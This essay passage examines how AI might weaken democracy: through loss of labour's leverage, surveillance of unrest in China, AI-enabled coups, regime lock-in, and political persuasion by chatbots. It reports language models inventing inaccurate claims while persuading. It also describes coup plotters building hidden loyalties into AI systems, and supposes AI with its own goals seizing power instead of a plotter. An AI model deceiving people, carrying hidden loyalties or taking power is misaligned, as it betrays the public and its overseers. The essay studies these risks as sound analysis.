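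History only partly fits this theory. Slave owners and feudal lords depended almost completely on other people's labour, so they forced those people to work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates today, foreigners do most of the work and cannot vote. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to work, which depends on whether they can organise, leave or fight back. So the need for labour cannot by itself explain why people have political rights, and people may keep those rights even if their labour is no longer needed.

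### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy with an oil state in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or keep them productive, because its income doesn't depend on them. Drago and Laine argue that artificial general intelligence could have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere. They expect firms to stop hiring entry-level workers and then replace workers at progressively higher levels. The weak job market for beginners fits the start of that sequence, but a lasting shift to remote work could also explain it.

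Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil were less democratic, other things being equal. He suggested that governments with oil money could tax people lightly, buy their support and pay for stronger security forces. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil states might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic.

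Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Before then, much of the money had gone abroad. If they are right, the harm depends on whether rulers control the revenue. Oil also seems more likely to keep dictatorships in power than to turn established democracies into dictatorships.

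One weakness in the comparison with oil states is that they usually own their oil, while private companies own most advanced AI. A government would have to tax those companies, and might come to depend on a few large ones instead of on its citizens. That could be bad for democracy too, but a company that can resist the government also limits what rulers can do.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969, when men and women had both been voting for more than half a century. The state taxes oil profits heavily, saves the proceeds in a public fund and spends roughly the fund's expected return. Norway has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world, which suggests that institutions built before a windfall can survive it. But most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so Norway's history doesn't show what happens when a democracy no longer needs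 income from its citizens' work.

### How economy, state and culture could stop depending on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument beyond government to large social systems in general. They claim that these systems serve people both because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because the systems need human work and thought to function. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

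In their account, firms adopt AI because it is cheaper and because developers can copy it, while people take years to train. Employers also pay taxes on wages and must follow labour laws that don't apply to software. Firms and students then invest less in skills they expect AI to have soon, which makes people even less competitive. Consumers account for around 70% of US spending, so businesses now have strong reasons to make what people want. People lose this influence as customers when their wages shrink.

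People could lose that influence while becoming richer. Suppose a hypothetical economy grew from 100 to 1,000 while households' share of spending fell from 70% to 10%. Households would spend 100 instead of 70, but companies would plan mostly for other customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, businesses running AI would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people could no longer afford necessities.

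A government that drew its taxes from AI profits would have less reason to support schools, health and civil liberties. It might also use AI to replace some of the officials, judges and soldiers who can now refuse an order. Culture could also come to depend less on people. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. If AI systems produced and spread much of what people read and watched, harmful ideas could survive even if they ruined the people who held them.

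Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can't be relied on to correct each other. If the government taxed AI companies and shared the money, that would shift the problem without solving it. Citizens who lived on government payments would depend on the state, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying against redistribution and on persuading the public to accept AI.

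They show that each system could weaken the others, but not that it would. By their own account, the links between the systems favour no particular interests, so voters could also use a healthy democracy to repair the economy. They don't estimate how much influence people could lose before recovery became impossible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, notes that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

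### Can votes, property and law outlast the need for labour?

Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that political power depends on work. Most no longer work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments take great care not to upset them. However, they live among working people who expect to grow old and would object if the state abandoned pensioners. A country where hardly anyone worked would lack those allies, though far more of its people would share an interest in protecting their benefits.

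Income from property could also replace wages. Let s be the labour share of national income and c the share of capital income that goes to ordinary people. Ordinary people then receive s + c(1 − s) of national income. If s fell from 60% to 20% and they received a fifth of capital income, their share of national income would fall from 68% to 36%. If they received three-fifths of capital income, it would fall only from 84% to 68%. These numbers are also invented, but they show why it matters who owns the machines before wages fall, because people who have lost their wages will struggle to buy shares.

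A government could spread ownership through a public fund. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's highest court later upheld the cut. Alaskans could still vote their politicians out at the next election, and the dividend has survived. But a payment that depends on a yearly political decision is less secure than shares people own, and even shares are secure only if courts will defend the owner.

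Laws and constitutions last partly because rulers who break them risk a backlash. Officials may refuse to cooperate, investors may leave and crowds may protest. AI would reduce this risk only if it could replace the officials and help control the crovds, and better tools for surveillance and repression could do some of this. Rulers also care about things other than money and safety, including their reputation, their beliefs and their families' future. Many rich countries, for example, look after severely disabled people who will never be able to work.

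Timing may matter most, because displaced workers would still be voters at first and governments would still need much of the population. That would be the time to demand shares in AI companies, higher taxes on capital or stronger legal rights. Drago and Laine recommend spreading AI that makes ordinary people more useful and strengthening democratic institutions before dependence on labour disappears. Voters would have several elections in which to respond if displacement took decades, but if it took three years, the owners of AI might gain enormous influence before a new tax had passed. A country that taxed AI heavily might also fear falling behind one that did not.

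### How capable would AI have to be?

The AI systems of 2026 may already be capable enough to reduce some hiring of beginners, because they only need to do part of a junior employee's work while a senior employee supervises. A large and lasting fall in the share of income that goes to workers would require AI to take over tasks faster than people found new ones. Many narrow tools could do that together, even if no single tool could do every task.

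Making a strike harmless is much harder, because machines would have to keep power stations, ports, farms and data centres running and handle unplanned repairs. This would probably require capable robots as well as software, while most of the evidence on jobs concerns office work. A government that wanted to do without its people would also need AI to replace many of its soldiers, police and officials. These systems would not need goals of their own, since they could follow the orders of an owner or a ruler.

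In that case, though, some people would still be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues also claim that everyone, including the owners, could lose control. This would require AI systems to make most of the important decisions in companies and governments, too quickly or in ways too complex for people to supervise. Competition could lead people to hand over these decisions one at a time, so the systems would not need to conspire or plan a takeover. But running a company or a ministry for years requires planning and pursuing long-term goals, so this claim comes closer to assuming superhuman agency than the claim that a small group of owners could leave everyone else powerless.

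## Could AI make authoritarian rule easier to impose and harder to end?

Even a government that no longer needed its people's labour would have to stop them from resisting. Dictators have always struggled with this because they can't watch everyone, and they depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order or join a plot. They also eventually die, and their successors often rule differently. AI could loosen all of these limits, though replacing an army would take far more capable AI than recognising faces in a crowd.

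The people around a dictator are usually a greater danger to him than the public is. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. A ruler who wants to stay in power therefore has to watch generals and ministers as well as ordinary citizens.

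### Watching a whole population

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of roughly 16 million people, but it still couldn't listen to everyone. If each person spent 20 minutes a day on the phone to one other person (an invented figure), it would take about 333,000 people working eight-hour shifts to listen to the resulting 2.7 million hours of daily conversation. If software transcribed every call and passed on one in a thousand, about 333 people could check those calls.

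Software can already transcribe speech and sort text by subject, so this use of AI doesn't depend on superhuman systems. The software would miss code words and flag many innocent people, but a dictatorship can question the wrong person with far less trouble than a democracy can.

A government can prevent a revolt without finding every opponent. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in a 1978 model of crowds. In a crowd of 100, the first person might be willing to protest alone, the second only after one other has started, the third only after two, and so on, until all 100 are protesting. If the police detain the second person beforehand, the first protests alone and nobody follows. Real police would not know exactly whom to detain, and a real crowd might include several people willing to go second. But if protests spread in roughly this way, surveillance that identifies a few early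 organisers could have a large effect.

Surveillance may also change how a government treats the wider population. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that as Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance, local governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can't identify its opponents has to keep the whole population reasonably satisfied, while one that can identify them may find it cheaper to arrest them.

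### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether AI suppresses unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. The episodes included protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. In a 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

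Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. When local unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something usually varies), the number of contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. That alone doesn't show that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology.

Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate changes in unrest that had little to do with the local economy or the quality of local government. When unrest broke out elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether it also occurred in a particular area. When they counted only the unrest that these conditions predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

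They used the weather again to test whether the purchases helped suppress unrest. Weather that favoured unrest had less effect in areas where the police had already bought more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect by about a quarter, and the reduction was larger where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI made no clear difference. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference either, which suggests that the reduction came from effective police use of the technology rather than from these areas having more modern governments.

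Although the weather was close to random, the purchases of facial recognition were not, so areas that bought a lot of it might have changed their policing in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues checked past unrest, police hiring and the career incentives of local politicians, and none of these explained the result. The estimate is also imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. Fewer protests also don't necessarily mean a longer-lasting regime, and Beraja and colleagues stress that they do not claim China owes its stability mainly to AI.

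Their other results suggest that repression could help pay for better tools of repression. Two years after a company won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software, including software for ordinary businesses. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. In a follow-up, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest.

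Uganda's government used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down on dissent after protests, according to a Quartz article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). It was also exploring ways to link the system to tax and immigration records. Established democracies use similar technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites British government documents on live facial recognition, as well as research on repression in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has monitored Uyghurs intensively. An elected leader who tried to stay in power illegally could use cameras and software that the police had already bought to catch criminals.

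### Bad information and better-organised opponents

Fear makes it harder for a dictator to find out what people think, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. Frightened people praise the government whatever they believe, and officials report that everything is going well. The economist Timur Kuran used this habit of hiding one's views to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

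When people feign support for a ruler out of fear, AI trained on their behaviour could learn a false picture of public opinion. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that autocracies are especially vulnerable to this because they lack the free press and open criticism that might expose the mistake. But private messages, purchases and location records are harder to fake than applause at a rally. A ruler might learn more from AI that analysed them than from frightened officials, at least until people learned to behave carefully in private too.

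Bad information leads to bad government, but governing badly may not bring a dictator down. The BTI, an index of political and economic change from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, puts 45 disorganised and corrupt regimes at the bottom of its efficiency scale, nearly all of them autocracies. In two of them, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, rulers stayed in power through years of economic failure.

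Opponents can also use new technology. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies that found social media helped protest movements, including one by Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) on the Russian network VK. AI could help a small group translate leaflets, give legal advice to people under arrest or search leaked documents for corruption. But a government that controls the telephone networks can shut them down, and organising online leaves records for the police to search. In a country with a strong state, AI probably helps the government more. This may differ where the police are poorly organised or the opposition can use foreign services.

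### Democratic decline before and without AI

Democracy is declining in many countries, for many reasons besides AI. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Those 44 countries contain 41% of the world's population. Only 18 countries were becoming more democratic. The counts are based on ratings from V-Dem, a project based in Sweden that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts.

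The number of declining democracies and hardening autocracies began to rise around the turn of the century, long before police could buy reliable facial recognition. The methods are mostly old. Of the 44 governments, 32 were increasing media censorship and 30 were repressing civil society. In Hungary, which had the largest decline among countries that were stable beforehand, Viktor Orbán's government gradually removed checks on its power, interfered with elections and restricted the press. Soldiers seized power in Burkina Faso and Myanmar. Nord and colleagues attribute a very fast decline in the United States to the concentration of power in the presidency. AI could make some of these methods cheaper, for example by automating censorship, but an index of democracy can't show how much of the decline AI caused.

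Experts may also be too pessimistic. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence that democracy had declined globally over the previous decade. Such measures can miss damage to courts and newspapers, so both sets of results may be partly right.

Voters can also reverse declines, as they did in Brazil and Poland. Ten of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic were recovering from an earlier decline. But 28 of the 44 declining countries had started as democracies, and 15 of those had already become autocracies. Eight of the other 13 were first counted as declining in the past two years. AI would matter most if it made recoveries rarer, for instance by helping a government find and disrupt its opponents before an election.

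### Replacing the people who could refuse

In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got into the building and voted within hours to end martial law. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out, an order he did not carry out. Yoon's attempt depended on other people, and not enough of them cooperated.

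*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. It describes three ways a small group, such as a president's circle or the leaders of an AI company, could gain the means to seize a country. The group could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only its leaders. It could build secret loyalties into systems that appeared to serve the public, then activate them after the army or government had come to rely on those systems. Or it could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan the coup, design weapons and break into its opponents' computers.

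Replacing human commanders with obedient machines could make a coup easier. If a coup needed 20 human commanders and each independently had a 95% chance of obeying, the chance that all of them would obey would be only 36% (0.95²⁰). Twenty copies of the same AI system would probably all make the same choice. That could also defeat a plotter, because copies trained to refuse illegal orders might all refuse. A lot therefore depends on who writes the AI's instructions and whether anyone else can check them.

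Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose follow from this. They want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and to let outsiders search the systems for hidden loyalties. Developers should also disclose what their systems can do and prevent any single company executive from using the most powerful ones unsupervised. Governments should require military AI to follow the law and should buy it from several companies, so that one compromised supplier could not control all of it. Courts and legislatures would need capable AI of their own to keep up with the executive branch.

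Many of these rules would need approval from the presidents and company leaders they are meant to restrain. An AI system's refusal to help a plotter is also useful only if the plotter can't retrain the system. The best time to adopt the safeguards is probably before anyone knows which group would gain from not having them.

This route needs much more than today's surveillance tools. To do without soldiers, a group would need machines that could occupy buildings, guard prisoners and either repair themselves or keep working without a large human crew. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as cyberattack and military strategy, but weaker systems could still reduce the number of people a plotter had to persuade. Beraja and colleagues found a small shift in this direction in China, where police departments hired fewer officers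 in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs.

Rivals inside the country would be another obstacle, because other ministries, companies and army units would also have AI unless one group had a large and exclusive lead. If a ruler replaced thousands of officers with one system, a rival who stole control of it could take over the whole force at once. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter would have to trust AI to seize power at the moment when people were least able to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it might not hand that power to the plotter. Unlike a human-led coup, this danger assumes the kind of agency that Dafoe's argument tries to do without.

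### What happens when the ruler dies

Totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life, have so far been short-lived. In a chapter on the danger of lasting totalitarian government (published in 2008, extracted on Econlib in 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan noted that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China allowed relatively normal lives after Mao died. The forum post *Stable totalitarianism* uses the term for a regime that survives for many millennia or for ever.

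Caplan thought such a regime would have to solve two problems. Each succession is a chance for reform, and people can see from free countries abroad that they could live differently. Longer lives or better ways to select loyal successors could reduce the first problem, and a world government could eliminate the second. On Econlib in 2008, he quoted his own estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, and admitted that it involved guesswork. If the risk of one emerging were spread evenly, that would be about 0.5% per century.

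A regime would have to become far more stable to last that long. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the same chance of collapse every year.

| Chance of falling each year | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 0.0000002% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% |

If better surveillance cut a regime's yearly risk of falling from 2% to 1%, many more people would spend their whole lives under it, but it would still almost certainly fall within a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the risk at about 0.07% a year through every succession, war and economic crisis. Evidence that AI reduces protests for a few years is therefore weak evidence that AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

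### How AI could lock in a regime

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) explain how AGI might bring the risk down that far. They list what made past institutions unstable, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, rebellion, and technological or social changes that favoured new values. They argue that a sufficiently powerful institution run by AGI could guard against all of them.

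The founders would first record their goals in detail. A written constitution leaves room for argument, so they might also store AI systems that understood the goals and could answer questions about new situations. Computers can preserve such a record almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies independently had a one in a million chance of getting an item wrong between checks, the majority would be wrong about that item only about three times in a trillion.

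AGI systems would then run the economy, the police and the army according to those goals. They wouldn't grow old, and if a system's behaviour changed, the institution could replace it with an earlier copy. The founders could die without being succeeded by someone who might soften their rule. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could survive for millions of years or longer, provided no outside power was strong enough to destroy it.

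This requires far more of AI than surveillance does. The systems would have to do nearly everything people do, including research and defence, and faithfully pursue the founders' goals in circumstances the founders never imagined. Copying a record protects it from decay but not from a mistake in the original, and a flaw shared by every copy could make them all fail together. The founders would also have to agree on what to preserve, though people who seize power together often turn on each other afterwards.

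Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of the author's case that this century could shape the very long-run future, and describes his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later explained the mechanism much more fully, but it mainly claims that lock-in would be technically feasible, which leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours considered permanent totalitarianism less likely than some other catastrophes it had examined, though it was very uncertain.

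Rival states are probably the largest obstacle to permanent authoritarian rule. A regime could control its own population completely and still lose a war or fall so far behind economically that its leaders chose to reform. It couldn't easily conquer its nuclear-armed rivals first, because their submarines will probably remain hard to find and could retaliate. Permanent rule over the whole world would therefore require an extraordinary lead in AI, an agreement among the major powers, or several regimes that each became permanent and left the others alone.

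Caplan warned that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could prepare the way for totalitarianism. A treaty on AI would fall far short of a world government, but its inspectors might need the power to monitor every large data centre. The treaty's members would have to decide what else the inspectors could look at and who could dismiss them.

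## Could AI weaken a society's ability to reason and decide together?

Voters can remove a bad government, and a parliament can reject a bad treaty, only if enough people can find out what is going on. Dafoe's fourth route begins with the possibility that AI damages this ability, known as epistemic security. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines it roughly as a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, shares and assesses reliable information. A country can have epistemic security even if its people argue bitterly about policy and believe some false things, as long as they could still, for example, discover that a reservoir was contaminated and agree to stop drinking from it.

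AI could damage epistemic security in at least three ways. It could persuade people in private conversations. It could fill public debate with fake participants, so that people can't tell what other citizens think. It could also make convincing fakes so common that people stop trusting genuine evidence, which would help anyone with something to hide. Researchers have tested persuasion far more thoroughly than the other two.

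### How conversations with AI change political opinions

In 2020 Dafoe thought that mass manipulation through psychological profiling, which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had advertised, was not yet possible but might become so. Experiments since then suggest that profiling adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model which side of a political statement to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with the model for about nine minutes. The researchers then compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

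The leading models of the time moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, but how developers refined it afterwards could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart.

The team also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive. Using this predictor to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine. A group with little money might therefore be able to build an effective persuader, although the team based its predictor on GPT-4o and trained it on more than 56,000 recorded conversations.

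Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the settings that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining every persuasive setting would produce a shift of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. David Rand, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that when a model runs out of accurate evidence, it starts making claims up.

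But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations made them more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. Developers might therefore be able to make their models more truthful without making them much less persuasive, at least on subjects with plenty of true arguments.

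Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to move than opinions about policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues asked more than 2,300 Americans to exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved almost four points towards her.

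The team found larger effects elsewhere. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. The largest shift came from about 500 people who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. In every country, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to the facts.

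Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they say realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But this compares ratings on a scale with votes, using separate experiments on different people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a direct test in which participants either talked to a chatbot or watched a 30-to-60-second campaign advert. Across three policy issues, the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive.

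### AI against expert persuaders

Campaigns already employ skilled human persuaders, so AI changes more if it can outdo them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss one of ten British policies by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000.

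| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models wrote almost instantly and averaged 294 words a message, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by about four points. When it had to write at human speed and length, its lead disappeared. So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes, and it might shrink in a spoken debate, which the researchers did not test.

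Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

Most of the persuasion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

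AI can also persuade people to act. In one of the 2026 experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to canvassers gave about seven pence more. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an experiment with 14,779 British adults, AI conversations also led people to sign real petitions. But the dense information that changes opinions most was less effective at getting people to act, so effects on opinions may be a poor guide to effects on actions.

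### Why a laboratory effect is not a population effect

The experiments paid people to have these conversations, and a campaign can't pay a whole electorate to argue with a chatbot. The average effect on the electorate depends on how many people talk to the system and how much of the change lasts:

average shift = effect on those who talk to it × share of people who do × share of the effect that lasts

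Suppose a conversation moves people by 4 points, 5% of the electorate has one, and half the effect remains on polling day. The average shift across the electorate is then 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. These numbers are invented, and the table shows results for other values.

| Effect on those who talk to it | Share of electorate | Share of effect that lasts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 5% | 50% | 0.1 points |
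| 4 points | 5% | 15% | 0.03 points |
| 4 points | 40% | 50% | 0.8 points |
| 10 points | 40% | 50% | 2 points |

Even these shifts may not change votes, because someone can feel slightly warmer towards a candidate and still vote for the other one. If a shift of 0.1 points meant that one voter in a thousand switched sides, the gap between two candidates would change by 0.2 percentage points. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, a gap of about 0.01 percentage points. A change of 0.2 points could have reversed that result, but so could many other things. Rival campaigns would also use AI, and some of their effects would cancel out.

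Exposure would rise most if people went to AI for political information themselves, as many now do. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites a survey from before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) cites another, in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, but only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

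Most of these people were asking a chatbot that nobody had instructed to persuade them. But a company could give a popular chatbot a political slant, either by choice or because a government forced the company to, and the slant would push millions of users in the same direction. Rival campaigns couldn't easily cancel this out, because they wouldn't control the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that the suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to it. People may also talk to a chatbot hundreds of times a year, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

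### Wrong answers about the 2026 midterms

Chatbots can mislead voters through factual mistakes, without any attempt at persuasion. In October 2026, the non-profit group Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI tools on questions that real voters ask. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained mistakes that could make someone miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, and ChatGPT about one time in ten. Anthropic replied that the testers had used a technical interface that might lack some of Claude's safeguards. The group said it found similar results when it tested the ordinary website.

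Across all questions, the group found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers. A start-up called Forum AI found at least one such error in almost 40% of answers, according to AFP. The difference suggests that error rates depend heavily on which questions testers ask and how strictly they mark the answers. Neither study counted how many voters acted on a wrong answer. Mistakes about deadlines could still stop some people from voting, although they wouldn't necessarily favour one party.

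Outsiders can also exploit chatbots. In late October, a video probably altered with AI showed a former student making an unfounded accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas. The video resembled earlier Russian disinformation. NewsGuard, a company that monitors disinformation, found that three AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the accusation as true. When AFP retested them after fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the tools cited the fact-checkers. A false story could therefore do most of its damage in the first few hours, before chatbots can find reliable reports.

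### Fake participants in public debate

People often judge an idea partly by how many others seem to support it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI-controlled accounts could exploit this habit. Older automated accounts tended to repeat the same messages, which made them fairly easy to detect. These AI-controlled accounts would each keep a distinct personality, remember past conversations and vary their wording while working towards a shared goal. They could join an online community months before mentioning politics, and change tactics based on people's responses.

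AI-run fake accounts could create a false majority without winning any arguments. Suppose that 1,000 people are discussing a proposal online, with 300 in favour and 700 against. If someone adds 400 convincing fake supporters, the two sides will look equal, and adding more would make the supporters look like the majority. Crowds can reach good judgments when their members think independently, but one operator would control all the fake supporters. If real people changed their minds as a result, the false impression would become more accurate.

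Schroeder and colleagues also worry that fake accounts could harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life. Propagandists may also target the text that AI models learn from. A pro-Russian network known as Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that companies training language models will collect them. If this works, propaganda could reach people through chatbots they trust.

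Schroeder and colleagues are arguing about what could happen, and their own historical example gives reason to doubt their argument. During the 2016 American election campaign, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI would remove the limits on cost and speed that human operators face. But the Russian operation also had trouble reaching people who didn't already agree with it, and producing more posts would not by itself solve that problem.

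Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on six US midterm races between 31 August and 19 October. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026) reports that about one post in nine showed signs of coming from inauthentic accounts, but Cyabra estimated that real users received 99.8% of views on the social network X. People ran some of the fake profiles, so the count doesn't measure AI activity alone. Cyabra found no evidence that the accounts had changed any votes.

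Platforms could look for suspicious coordination between accounts instead of judging whether each post is true. This is difficult because genuine protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar messages. Platforms also have a financial reason to ignore fake accounts, which make a site seem busier to advertisers.

### When people can dismiss true evidence as fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that dishonest people get when the public knows that convincing fakes exist. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a large crowd in a photograph, even though many people had filmed the crowd.

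An example with invented numbers shows why even sensible people might trust genuine evidence less as convincing fakes become more common. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a politician has taken a bribe. If he has, there is a 50% chance that a genuine video of it will emerge. If he hasn't, there is a 1% chance that someone will release a convincing fake. Someone who sees a video should then be about 93% sure that he is guilty (0.10 ÷ 0.108). If the chance of a fake rises to 20%, the same video should leave them only about 38% sure (0.10 ÷ 0.26).

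Experiments suggest that the liar's dividend is real but limited. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Falsely calling the story misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but was largely ineffective when they had seen it on video. These false claims did not reduce general trust in the media. The researchers ran the experiments when convincing fake videos were still fairly rare, so video may offer less protection against such claims now.

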